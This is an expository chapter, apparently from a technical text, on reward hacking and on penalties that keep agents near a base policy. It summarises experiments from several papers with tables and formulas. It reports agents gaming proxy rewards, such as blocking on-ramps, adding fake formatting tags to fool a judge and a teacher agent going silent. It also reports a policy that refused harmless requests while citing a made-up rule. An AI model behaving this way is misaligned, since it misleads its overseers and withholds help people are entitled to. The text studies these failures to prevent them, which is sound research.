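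The choice of divergence also matters. A KL penalty grows with the logarithm of how much more common the agent makes an action, so making an action a thousand times more common adds only 6.9 to the penalty each time the agent takes it. The chi-squared divergence grows in proportion to the ratio itself. With the penalty that the theorem recommends for the robot, 0.31 times √χ², the best policy takes the edge 99.2% of the time and the crowd 0.8%. Its true reward is 0.91, whereas no KL weight gets above 0.57.

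### Actions and their consequences

Most methods in earlier sections penalise differences between the agent's and the base policy's action probabilities in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Their proof uses a state where one action leads to a harmful state the agent can never leave. The base policy takes that action with probability 1 − γ, and the hacking policy takes it with twice that probability.

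The chance per step of entering the harmful state rises from 1% to 2%, and the KL divergence between the two sets of action probabilities is only 0.004. But with γ at 0.99, the share of discounted time spent in that state rises from a half to two-thirds among the runs that pass through this part of the environment. An occupancy penalty responds to that change because it compares how much time the two policies spend in each state.

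When a language model gives a single answer to a prompt, the difference in occupancy between two policies equals the difference in their actions, because the model doesn't affect which prompt it receives. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two measures to differ once models hold long conversations or use tools.

Nobody can calculate occupancy measures exactly for a large task, so the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the agent's steps from the base policy's, much as POfD does with demonstrations. They used the classifier's output to estimate the ratio μ/μ₀. They call the method occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO).

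### Five tasks with a wrong reward

They tested four kinds of penalty, using either KL or chi-squared divergence on either actions or occupancy, in five tasks:

- **Traffic.** A few autonomous cars drive among simulated human drivers. The true reward is lower total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The base policy follows a standard model of human driving.
- **Pandemic.** The agent sets the level of lockdown in a simulated population. The proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
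- **Glucose.** The agent gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients. The true reward is the patient's health, but the proxy puts the cost of insulin first.
- **Language model.** A small reward model is the proxy, and a larger, more robust one stands in for the true reward.
- **Tomatoes.** A robot waters plants in a small grid. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears to be watered.

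The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. The occupancy rows compare states and actions together.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
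| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward, no penalty | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

In all five tasks, the proxy correlated with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, but an agent trained without a penalty earned far less true reward than the base policy. In the traffic task, the autonomous cars learned to block the on-ramps. Cars already on the highway sped up, which raised the average speed, while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

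Penalising actions did not help in the glucose task. An agent that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalising occupancy prevented this and achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. It achieved 84% in the traffic task but only 11% in the pandemic task. In the pandemic task, a version that compared only states reached −10.24 with KL, still far from −2.65. Where the best behaviour is very unlike the base policy's, a permanent penalty for departing from that policy may prevent disaster but give up most of the possible gain.

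These results use the best weight for each penalty, as measured by the true reward. A designer without access to that reward could not choose the weight this way. The chi-squared and occupancy penalties also tended to do well over a wider range of weights, so a poorly chosen weight does less harm. The weights stayed constant during training, so the experiments compare different penalty strengths, including no penalty, but not schedules that change the strength over time.

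### The same task with two rewards

A comparison from language models comes close to isolating the effect of the reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two small chat models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. In one version of the training, a program checked the final answer. In the other, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters was given the correct answer and judged the final answer. Both versions also gave some reward for the right format. The base policy was the published chat model, not a clone of human solutions. The table shows percentage accuracy on test problems.

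| Model | Reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Program | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Judge | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Program | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Judge | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |

On the same problems, the effect of removing the penalty depended on the source of the reward. When the program supplied the reward, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about eight points and the larger one's by almost nothing. When the judge supplied the reward, the larger model fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without the penalty and improved to 55.5% with it. For the smaller model, the penalty's benefit was within the variation between runs. The researchers saw unpenalised models add excessive brackets and made-up formatting tags, which earned undeserved high scores from the judge.

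They did not tune the weight of the KL penalty in these tests, so a better weight might have reduced the penalty's drawbacks or increased its benefit.

### Preparing for the worst reward

Designers rarely know the true reward, and many different rewards could have the same correlation with their proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy and a fixed mean and standard deviation under the base policy. They train the agent to maximise its score under whichever of these rewards gives its policy the lowest score.

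The adversary's best choice has an exact formula. With G for the proxy gain in standard deviations, the agent maximises

r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

This version differs from ORPO mainly in subtracting G². The proxy cannot rise without some departure from the base policy, and this version penalizes only the departure beyond that. The weight on this excess, relative to the proxy gain, is √(1 − r²)/r. It equals 1.73 when r is 0.5, 0.48 when r is 0.9 and 0.14 when r is 0.99, and it too reaches zero only for a perfect proxy.

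The formula gives the exact worst case, so its guarantee is never weaker than the earlier one. For the robot, it predicts the actual change in true reward at every β in the table. This is because only two rewards satisfy the constraints when there are three routes, and the robot's true reward happens to be the worse of them. In a larger task, many rewards would satisfy the constraints, and the actual change in true reward would usually be better than the worst case.

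The adversary can assign an arbitrarily low reward to anything the base policy never does, because no data contradict it. A robust agent therefore never tries such actions, however good they are. This is the opposite of what Silver and Sutton want from an agent that learns beyond human experience.

Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than ORPO in five environments, and higher average reward with less variation over a wide range of correlations. They also describe a version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed or waiting time. The adversary then chooses a readable list of weights, so designers can see which feature their policy is most exposed to. But somebody still has to choose r, and setting it too high weakens the protection.

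### Resets, a hidden form of decay

A designer can withdraw the pull toward the base policy without changing β, by replacing the reference with the current policy from time to time. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) penalise distance from a reference model that they update during training, and describe this as standard practice.

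The exponential formula shows what resets should do. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the first round multiplies every action's base probability by exp(r(a)/β), where r(a) is now the action's proxy reward. The next round starts from the result and multiplies by the same factor again. After k rounds,

π_k(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(k · r(a)/β)

which is the policy that a single round would give with a weight of β/k. The delivery robot with β held at 1 would therefore match β = 0.5 after two rounds, β = 0.25 after four and β = 0.1 after ten. Its designers could truthfully report that they never lowered the penalty.

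Ackermann and colleagues tested this prediction on models that learn to summarise Reddit posts. The usual reward model served as the proxy, and a larger "gold" reward model replaced the human raters and represented the true reward. For a model with 1 billion parameters, they compared training at a fixed β of 0.06 to training at a β of 0.3 with a reset every 200 steps. After 1,200 steps the two had similar proxy rewards, roughly as the formula predicts. But the gold reward was much higher with resets, whereas the formula predicts identical policies, which would earn the same true reward.

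The table shows how often, in per cent, the gold model preferred a trained model's summary to the reference summary.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed base policy | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

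The researchers also tried open decay, which keeps the original base policy and lowers the weight to β/i in round i. In theory, this has the same target as resetting in every round. It did clearly better than a constant weight but not as well as resets. Partial decay can therefore help even when the reward is a flawed model of the true one, as it does for the delivery robot down to β = 0.55.

Their explanation for the difference concerns the path that training takes. A reward model's mistakes often look like narrow peaks, where a trivial change in an answer produces a large jump in its score. If the true reward varies smoothly, similar answers should deserve similar scores, so a sharp jump is probably an error. Suppose the proxy scores of two similar answers differ by more than K, while their true scores can differ by at most D, which is smaller than K. The researchers prove that the reward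 model's prediction loss then exceeds the best possible loss by at least

2 · (σ(K) − σ(D))² · probability of drawing such a pair

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a preference probability, as in T-REX. A policy that avoids sharp peaks therefore avoids one source of error.

Resets seem to help keep the policy where the reward model is more accurate. At the start of each round, the reward rises quickly and the gradient, which measures how sharply the objective changes with the model's parameters, becomes large. If training continues after the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the model settles in a flatter region. In the summarisation runs, the reward model's loss on the current outputs fell at the same time. The next round then starts where the reward model is more accurate, and the new penalty keeps the policy nearby. Lowering β while still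 penalising distance from the original base policy does not have this effect.

The proof assumes continuous actions, but words are discrete. Resets also did not help on every task. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets won 27.1% of comparisons with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while a fixed KL penalty won 27.6%. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 49.2% and 52.8%.

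Penalising the size of the gradient directly, with no KL term, did better than either, at 29.2% and 59.2%. On the maths problems with a weak judge, the same method raised the larger model's accuracy to 67.8%, compared with 55.5% for the KL penalty. So designers may be able to drop the penalty for moving away from the base policy if they replace it with another safeguard. But Ackermann and colleagues warn that a reward can also be wrong over a flat region, and that their method might then make hacking worse. A harm that the reward omits, like the robot's collisions, could easily be this kind of error.

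### What a safer schedule would watch

The proxy reward rises whether or not the agent's behaviour is improving, so when the reward is doubtful, the schedule for lowering β needs information from another source. The most direct source is a *held-out check*, in which people or a trusted test periodically score a sample of the agent's behaviour, and the agent never trains on those scores. The designers lower β only while these scores keep rising.

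Such checks are better for detecting a large drop in true reward than for finding the best weight. Over 200 crossings, the delivery robot's average true reward at β = 0.5 is 0.56, with a standard error of about 0.11, which is too large to distinguish it from the 0.49 earned at β = 1. The fall to −0.67 at β = 0.25 would be obvious. Ackermann and colleagues tested part of this idea by using a judge's win rate to decide when to stop their AlpacaFarm runs, but they did not use the win rate to control the weight.

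An earlier warning comes from measuring the correlation again on the agent's *current* behaviour. For a single decision, differentiating the exponential formula gives

change in average true reward per unit of 1/β = covariance of true and proxy reward under the current policy

so lowering β helps exactly as long as the two rewards still rise and fall together in what the agent now does. For the robot, the correlation starts at 0.74, drops to 0.38 at β = 1 and is −0.09 at β = 0.5, just past the peak. By β = 0.25 it is −0.87. The original correlation of 0.74 would have given no hint of this.

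Laidlaw and colleagues measured the correlation after training and confirmed that it had broken down in their unpenalised agents. Ackermann and colleagues tracked two related signals during training: the reward model's accuracy on current outputs and the size of the gradient. In their maths runs with a judge, the gradient grew as hacking began. Neither team made its schedule respond to these signals.

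The bound also suggests setting a *floor* for β while r may be less than 1. Estimating r is hard because a sample can easily miss rare failures. If designers score 100 of the couriers' crossings, there is a 90% chance that none of them goes straight through the crowd. The two rewards then agree throughout the sample, r comes out as 1, and the formula gives a penalty of zero. With 1,000 crossings the chance of missing the problem is still 37%, and it takes about 3,000 to reduce it to 5%. A less laborious approach is to collect many crossings and have people examine only those with the highest proxy reward, since optimisation will make these more common. A cautious designer would still base the floor on a lower r than the sample implies.

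The results with constant penalties in the five tasks show that keeping the weight above zero can prevent hacking, but they do not test a schedule that lowers the weight to a floor and holds it there. Ackermann and colleagues' β/i schedule never reaches zero in a finite run, but its final value depends on the length of training, not the quality of the reward.

Finally, the designers need a rule for raising the weight again, because any check that relies on samples will sometimes come too late. If the checked reward falls below the base policy's level, they could return β to its last safe value and hold it there until they have corrected the reward. This works only if they have kept the original base policy. With the couriers' policy as the base, raising β to 1 brings the robot's true reward back to 0.49, provided that training reaches the new optimum. After four rounds of resets at β = 1,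 however, the base policy goes through the crowd 15% of the time, and even an infinite β leaves the true reward at −0.67. None of the experiments by Laidlaw, Liu, Ackermann and their colleagues described here tests such a rule.

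## When staying close to human behaviour fails to prevent reward hacking

Raising the imitation weight after an agent has gone wrong helps only if a high weight restrains the agent. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the KL penalty as the usual safeguard against errors in a learned reward. The penalty works for the delivery robot because the reward errors are modest and the base policy describes the couriers exactly. It can fail when reward errors are enormous or when the base policy is only an imitation of people. In experiments with language models, the penalty has sometimes prevented reward hacking and sometimes made little difference.

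### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

Because the KL penalty grows so slowly, an agent can make a very rare action millions of times more common at little cost, as long as it still takes that action only occasionally. Suppose the base policy produces a certain output once in a billion attempts, and the agent raises this to once in a hundred without otherwise changing its behaviour. The KL divergence is

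0.01 · log(0.01 / 10⁻⁹) + 0.99 · log(0.99) ≈ 0.15 nats

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the reward model mistakenly scores that output at 31,600 and everything else averages zero, the agent's average proxy reward rises by about 316.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that such gains have no limit when the proxy reward is *heavy-tailed* under the base policy. A reward is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t. The chance of 1/x² assumed in the table meets this condition.

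| Mistaken reward | Chance under the base policy | Chance under the agent | Average gain | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31,600 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 316 | 0.15 |
| 3.16 million | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 316 | 0.002 |
| 316 million | 1 in 100 quadrillion | 1 in a million | 316 | 0.00002 |

The gain stays the same while the divergence shrinks toward zero. The agent in the last row behaves like the base policy in all but one attempt in a million, so its true reward hardly changes unless that one output matters enormously. The result is therefore usually a useless agent with a very high score rather than a disaster.

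A larger β doesn't solve the problem. In the exponential formula, β = 1,000 multiplies the odds of the output with reward 31,600 by exp(31.6), or about 50 trillion, which outweighs its rarity. Raising β to 10,000 would keep that output rare, but not the one with reward 3.16 million. With a heavy-tailed reward, the sum Z is infinite for every β, so no best policy exists. A quantilizer with q = 0.1, by contrast, could raise the chance of the output with reward 31,600 to at most one in 100 million.

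Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training will find these policies. With a fixed penalty, they think it more likely that the reward and the divergence will both keep growing, which might still bring true improvement. They worry more about designers who cap the divergence or keep adjusting β to hit a target. An agent at the cap can still raise its score by making its rare hacks more extreme, and it may give up ordinary quality to stay within the cap.

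### When the penalty does contain errors

The same paper shows that the penalty works when the proxy reward is light-tailed, because limiting the divergence then also limits the gain in proxy reward. If the reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a one-in-a-billion output scores only about 6, so producing it once in a hundred attempts raises the average reward by only about 0.06. No policy could gain more than about 0.55 at a divergence of 0.15.

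Kwa and colleagues prove a stronger result for errors that are also independent of the true reward. If the true reward is light-tailed too and has no upper limit, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. Suppose true reward and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 9. The best policy then gains 10/β in proxy reward and 1/β in true reward. Nine-tenths of the apparent improvement is error, but reducing β still always increases true reward, so this defence of the KL penalty also supports weakening it.

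Independence is a more demanding condition than errors averaging zero at every level of quality. In one of their counterexamples, only middling outputs have errors, and those errors average zero. An output with an extremely high score is then much more likely to be middling and overrated by the proxy than to be excellent, so stricter selection for high scores can't raise average quality beyond the middling range.

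The researchers tested whether rewards from two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling with 7 billion, were heavy-tailed or light-tailed. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with Starling. The rewards looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, except that Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for inputs that Starling overrated. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats. In the made-up example, the policy gained 316 with a divergence of only 0.15 nats.

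This is some evidence against heavy tails in those two models, though the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. It provides little evidence about the independence assumption, which Kwa and colleagues think real errors violate. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training from human feedback has worked as well as it has.

### Close to the imitation, far from the people

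Even when the base policy has only modest errors, a penalty can only keep the agent close to that policy. If designers clone the policy from recordings of people they trust, it only approximates those people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that an agent that stays close to the approximation may not be close to the people themselves.

Suppose the couriers never walk through a crowd, but the cloned policy gives that route a probability of 0.1%. The couriers' divergence from the clone is only 0.001 nats, so the clone is excellent by the usual standard of imitation learning. A robot that copies the clone exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the couriers, because the robot sometimes does something they never do. This is possible because KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, does not obey the triangle inequality,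 so two policies close to a third need not be close to each other. The robot could even go through the crowd 5% of the time and still have a divergence of only 0.15 nats from the clone.

A better clone would give that route a lower probability, but a careful imitator can't reduce it to zero in a situation it has never seen. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised imitator that considers every possible prediction program and halves a program's initial probability for each extra bit of length. Their argument runs as follows:

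1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrators well.
2. Write a longer version that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and afterwards pursues the highest possible reward.
3. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the longer program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the probability of the original.
4. Both programs fit the recordings equally well, so no amount of past data changes that ratio.

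When the event occurs, the imitator must give reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about 2^−Δ. The agent can then switch to that behaviour permanently, and the switch adds at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, to its total divergence from the imitator. If Δ were 20, this would be about 14 nats, however long the agent continued. The agent could imitate people faithfully until the event, which would leave all of its permitted divergence for the switch. More demonstrations make the remaining unprecedented events harder to describe, which raises Δ, but extremely slowly.

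The theorem shows only that regularisation can fail. Its imitator cannot be built, and the danger arises only if near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour. Limiting KL divergence is also safer than some alternatives. Cohen and colleagues prove that if designers limit total variation distance instead, only reward-maximising actions become more probable, even when the base policy imitates the trusted people perfectly.

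### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. The language model Mixtral played the student and served as the base policy. The agent's reward was a small classifier's score of how positive the student's replies sounded.

The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, which is common in language-model training, but they couldn't find a good weight. Either the agent ignored the penalty once it had discovered a high-reward strategy, or the penalty stopped it from learning at all. They therefore gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

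When allowed a KL divergence of 20 nats from the base policy, the agent learned to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, and the classifier gave each one a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its allowed divergence on the first few empty replies. After those, Mixtral predicted more of the same, so continuing added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent did this less consistently. GPT-3.5 judged the base policy the better teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent.

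A policy that is 10 nats from the base policy can concentrate on behaviour that the base policy produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's. Doubling the length of the conversations without raising the budget did not make silence rarer, and with a budget of 20 nats it made silence more common. A policy can therefore behave completely differently from the base policy even when the average divergence per token is low.

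The small experiment used one base model and one artificial reward, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. It produced a teacher that was unhelpful but not dangerous. The teacher's silence was simple and well rewarded, but it was not simple *because* it maximised reward, so the experiment did not test that step of the theory.

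### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic base policy. It keeps every model of the demonstrators that remains plausible and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models of the couriers remain:

| Route | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the crowd | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
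| Along the edge | 30% | 39.5% | 34% | 30% |
| Straight through | 0% | 0.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 10% |

The lowest figures add up to 90%, so the imitator asks a person what to do in the remaining 10% of cases. If one of the models describes the couriers correctly, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the couriers do. A penalty for departing from the imitator's behaviour is then at least as strict as a penalty for departing from the couriers' own behaviour, and anything the couriers never do stays forbidden. The imitator also asks for help less often as it learns.

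Nobody has tested this method on a realistic task, because Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to compute it. An ensemble of cloned policies might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend using an ensemble where mistakes could be catastrophic, since every model in it might fail to account for the same possibility. They also accept that the method would limit how far an agent could surpass people. It would also not rule out harmful actions that the demonstrators occasionally take.

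### What happened when researchers varied the penalty

An early and influential test used base policies trained on human demonstrations. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fine-tuned GPT-3 models on answers that people had written. Their "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled the data for the smaller proxies on which they trained the policies. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

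gold reward = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, it would peak at a divergence of about 7 and fall back to the starting level at about 55. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. It also found that models with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length, much as the teacher settled on silence.

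Gao, Schulman and Hilton tried several penalty weights in one setting. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, not on the weight. A penalty made the policy settle sooner, so its effect was like stopping training early. A penalty can still protect an agent if it stops the policy before the gold reward peaks, but designers could get the same protection by ending training at that point. The researchers warned that this finding might be especially sensitive to other training settings.

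Liu, Yu and colleagues (March 2026) reported a similar result with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model on scores from 0 to 9, given by a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason before answering. A much larger model served as the gold judge. Its scores showed similar reward hacking at KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1.

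This evidence comes from one base policy and one judge, and the base policy was a finished chat model rather than a clone of human demonstrations. Evaluation by another model can also miss hacking. In a separate part of the study, the gold judge highly rewarded a policy that a reasoning judge had trained, although the policy had learned to refuse harmless requests, cite a made-up rule against them and praise its own refusal. The gold judge did catch a lot of hacking in the comparison of weights.

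### Why the results differ

A penalty had large benefits in the correlated-proxy experiments and on the maths problems with a weak judge. The table lists these results alongside the less favourable ones.

| Experiment | Base policy | How researchers set the penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues, five tasks | Varied; a model of human driving in traffic | Best weight by true reward | Prevented collapse in most tasks |
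| Ackermann and colleagues, maths with a judge | Published chat model | One untuned weight | Prevented the larger model's collapse |
| Gao, Schulman and Hilton | Trained on human demonstrations | Several weights | Like early stopping |
| Cohen and colleagues | Mixtral, without chat training | Total budget of 10 or 20 nats | Silent teacher |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | Published chat model | Five weights up to 0.1 | Similar hacking at every weight |

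The choice of divergence explains some of the difference. Shifting towards rare outputs can incur only a small KL penalty, but it incurs a large penalty under the chi-squared divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues favour. In each row of the heavy-tail table, √χ² is about 316, as large as the gain. However, the theorem behind the chi-squared penalty requires a finite standard deviation, which a tail of 1/x² narrowly lacks. An ordinary KL penalty worked well in the correlated-proxy language task, so using KL can't be the whole reason for the failures.

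The penalty's *weight* probably matters more. Laidlaw and colleagues could tune theirs on the true reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues used a training method that divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of sampled answers. At a weight of 0.1, an improvement of one standard deviation therefore justifies moving up to 10 nats from the base policy, which was far enough to make the teacher mostly silent. As the sampled answers all approach the top score, that standard deviation shrinks, so a smaller improvement justifies the same move. A weight well above 0.1 might have prevented the hacking, but it might also have prevented the learning. Tuning can't be the full explanation either, since the penalty in the maths test helped without being tuned.

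Researchers have not isolated the effect of the base policy. Human demonstrations did not make the penalty better than early stopping in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, while an ordinary chat model was a good enough anchor for the maths problems. The effect should depend on how readily the base policy produces the particular hack, but none of the five studies varied that while keeping the reward the same.

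The kind of reward error may matter too. Liu, Yu and colleagues saw hacking with scores from 0 to 9, which can't have a heavy tail, so enormous rewards did not cause it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that overrated outputs tend to be bad ones, which would also explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw gold reward fall instead of levelling off. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, focus on whether the reward model correctly places an answer above or below the average of its group. If it wrongly places a bad answer above the average, training makes that answer more common. Their method gives less influence to answers that a small change to the reward model would move across that average, and it beat the alternatives they tested in most cases. A KL penalty doesn't distinguish between reliable and unreliable scores.

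Nobody has yet explained why overrated outputs are so often bad. It is also unclear why staying near a *recent* policy seems to work better than staying near the original one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton noticed that their training algorithm, which limits how far each update moves from the previous policy, led to less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did, but they could not explain why. The periodic resets that Ackermann and colleagues tested fit the same pattern. Longer rounds between resets gave a better trade-off between divergence and gold reward, though repeated resets also let the policy drift from the human behaviour it first imitated.
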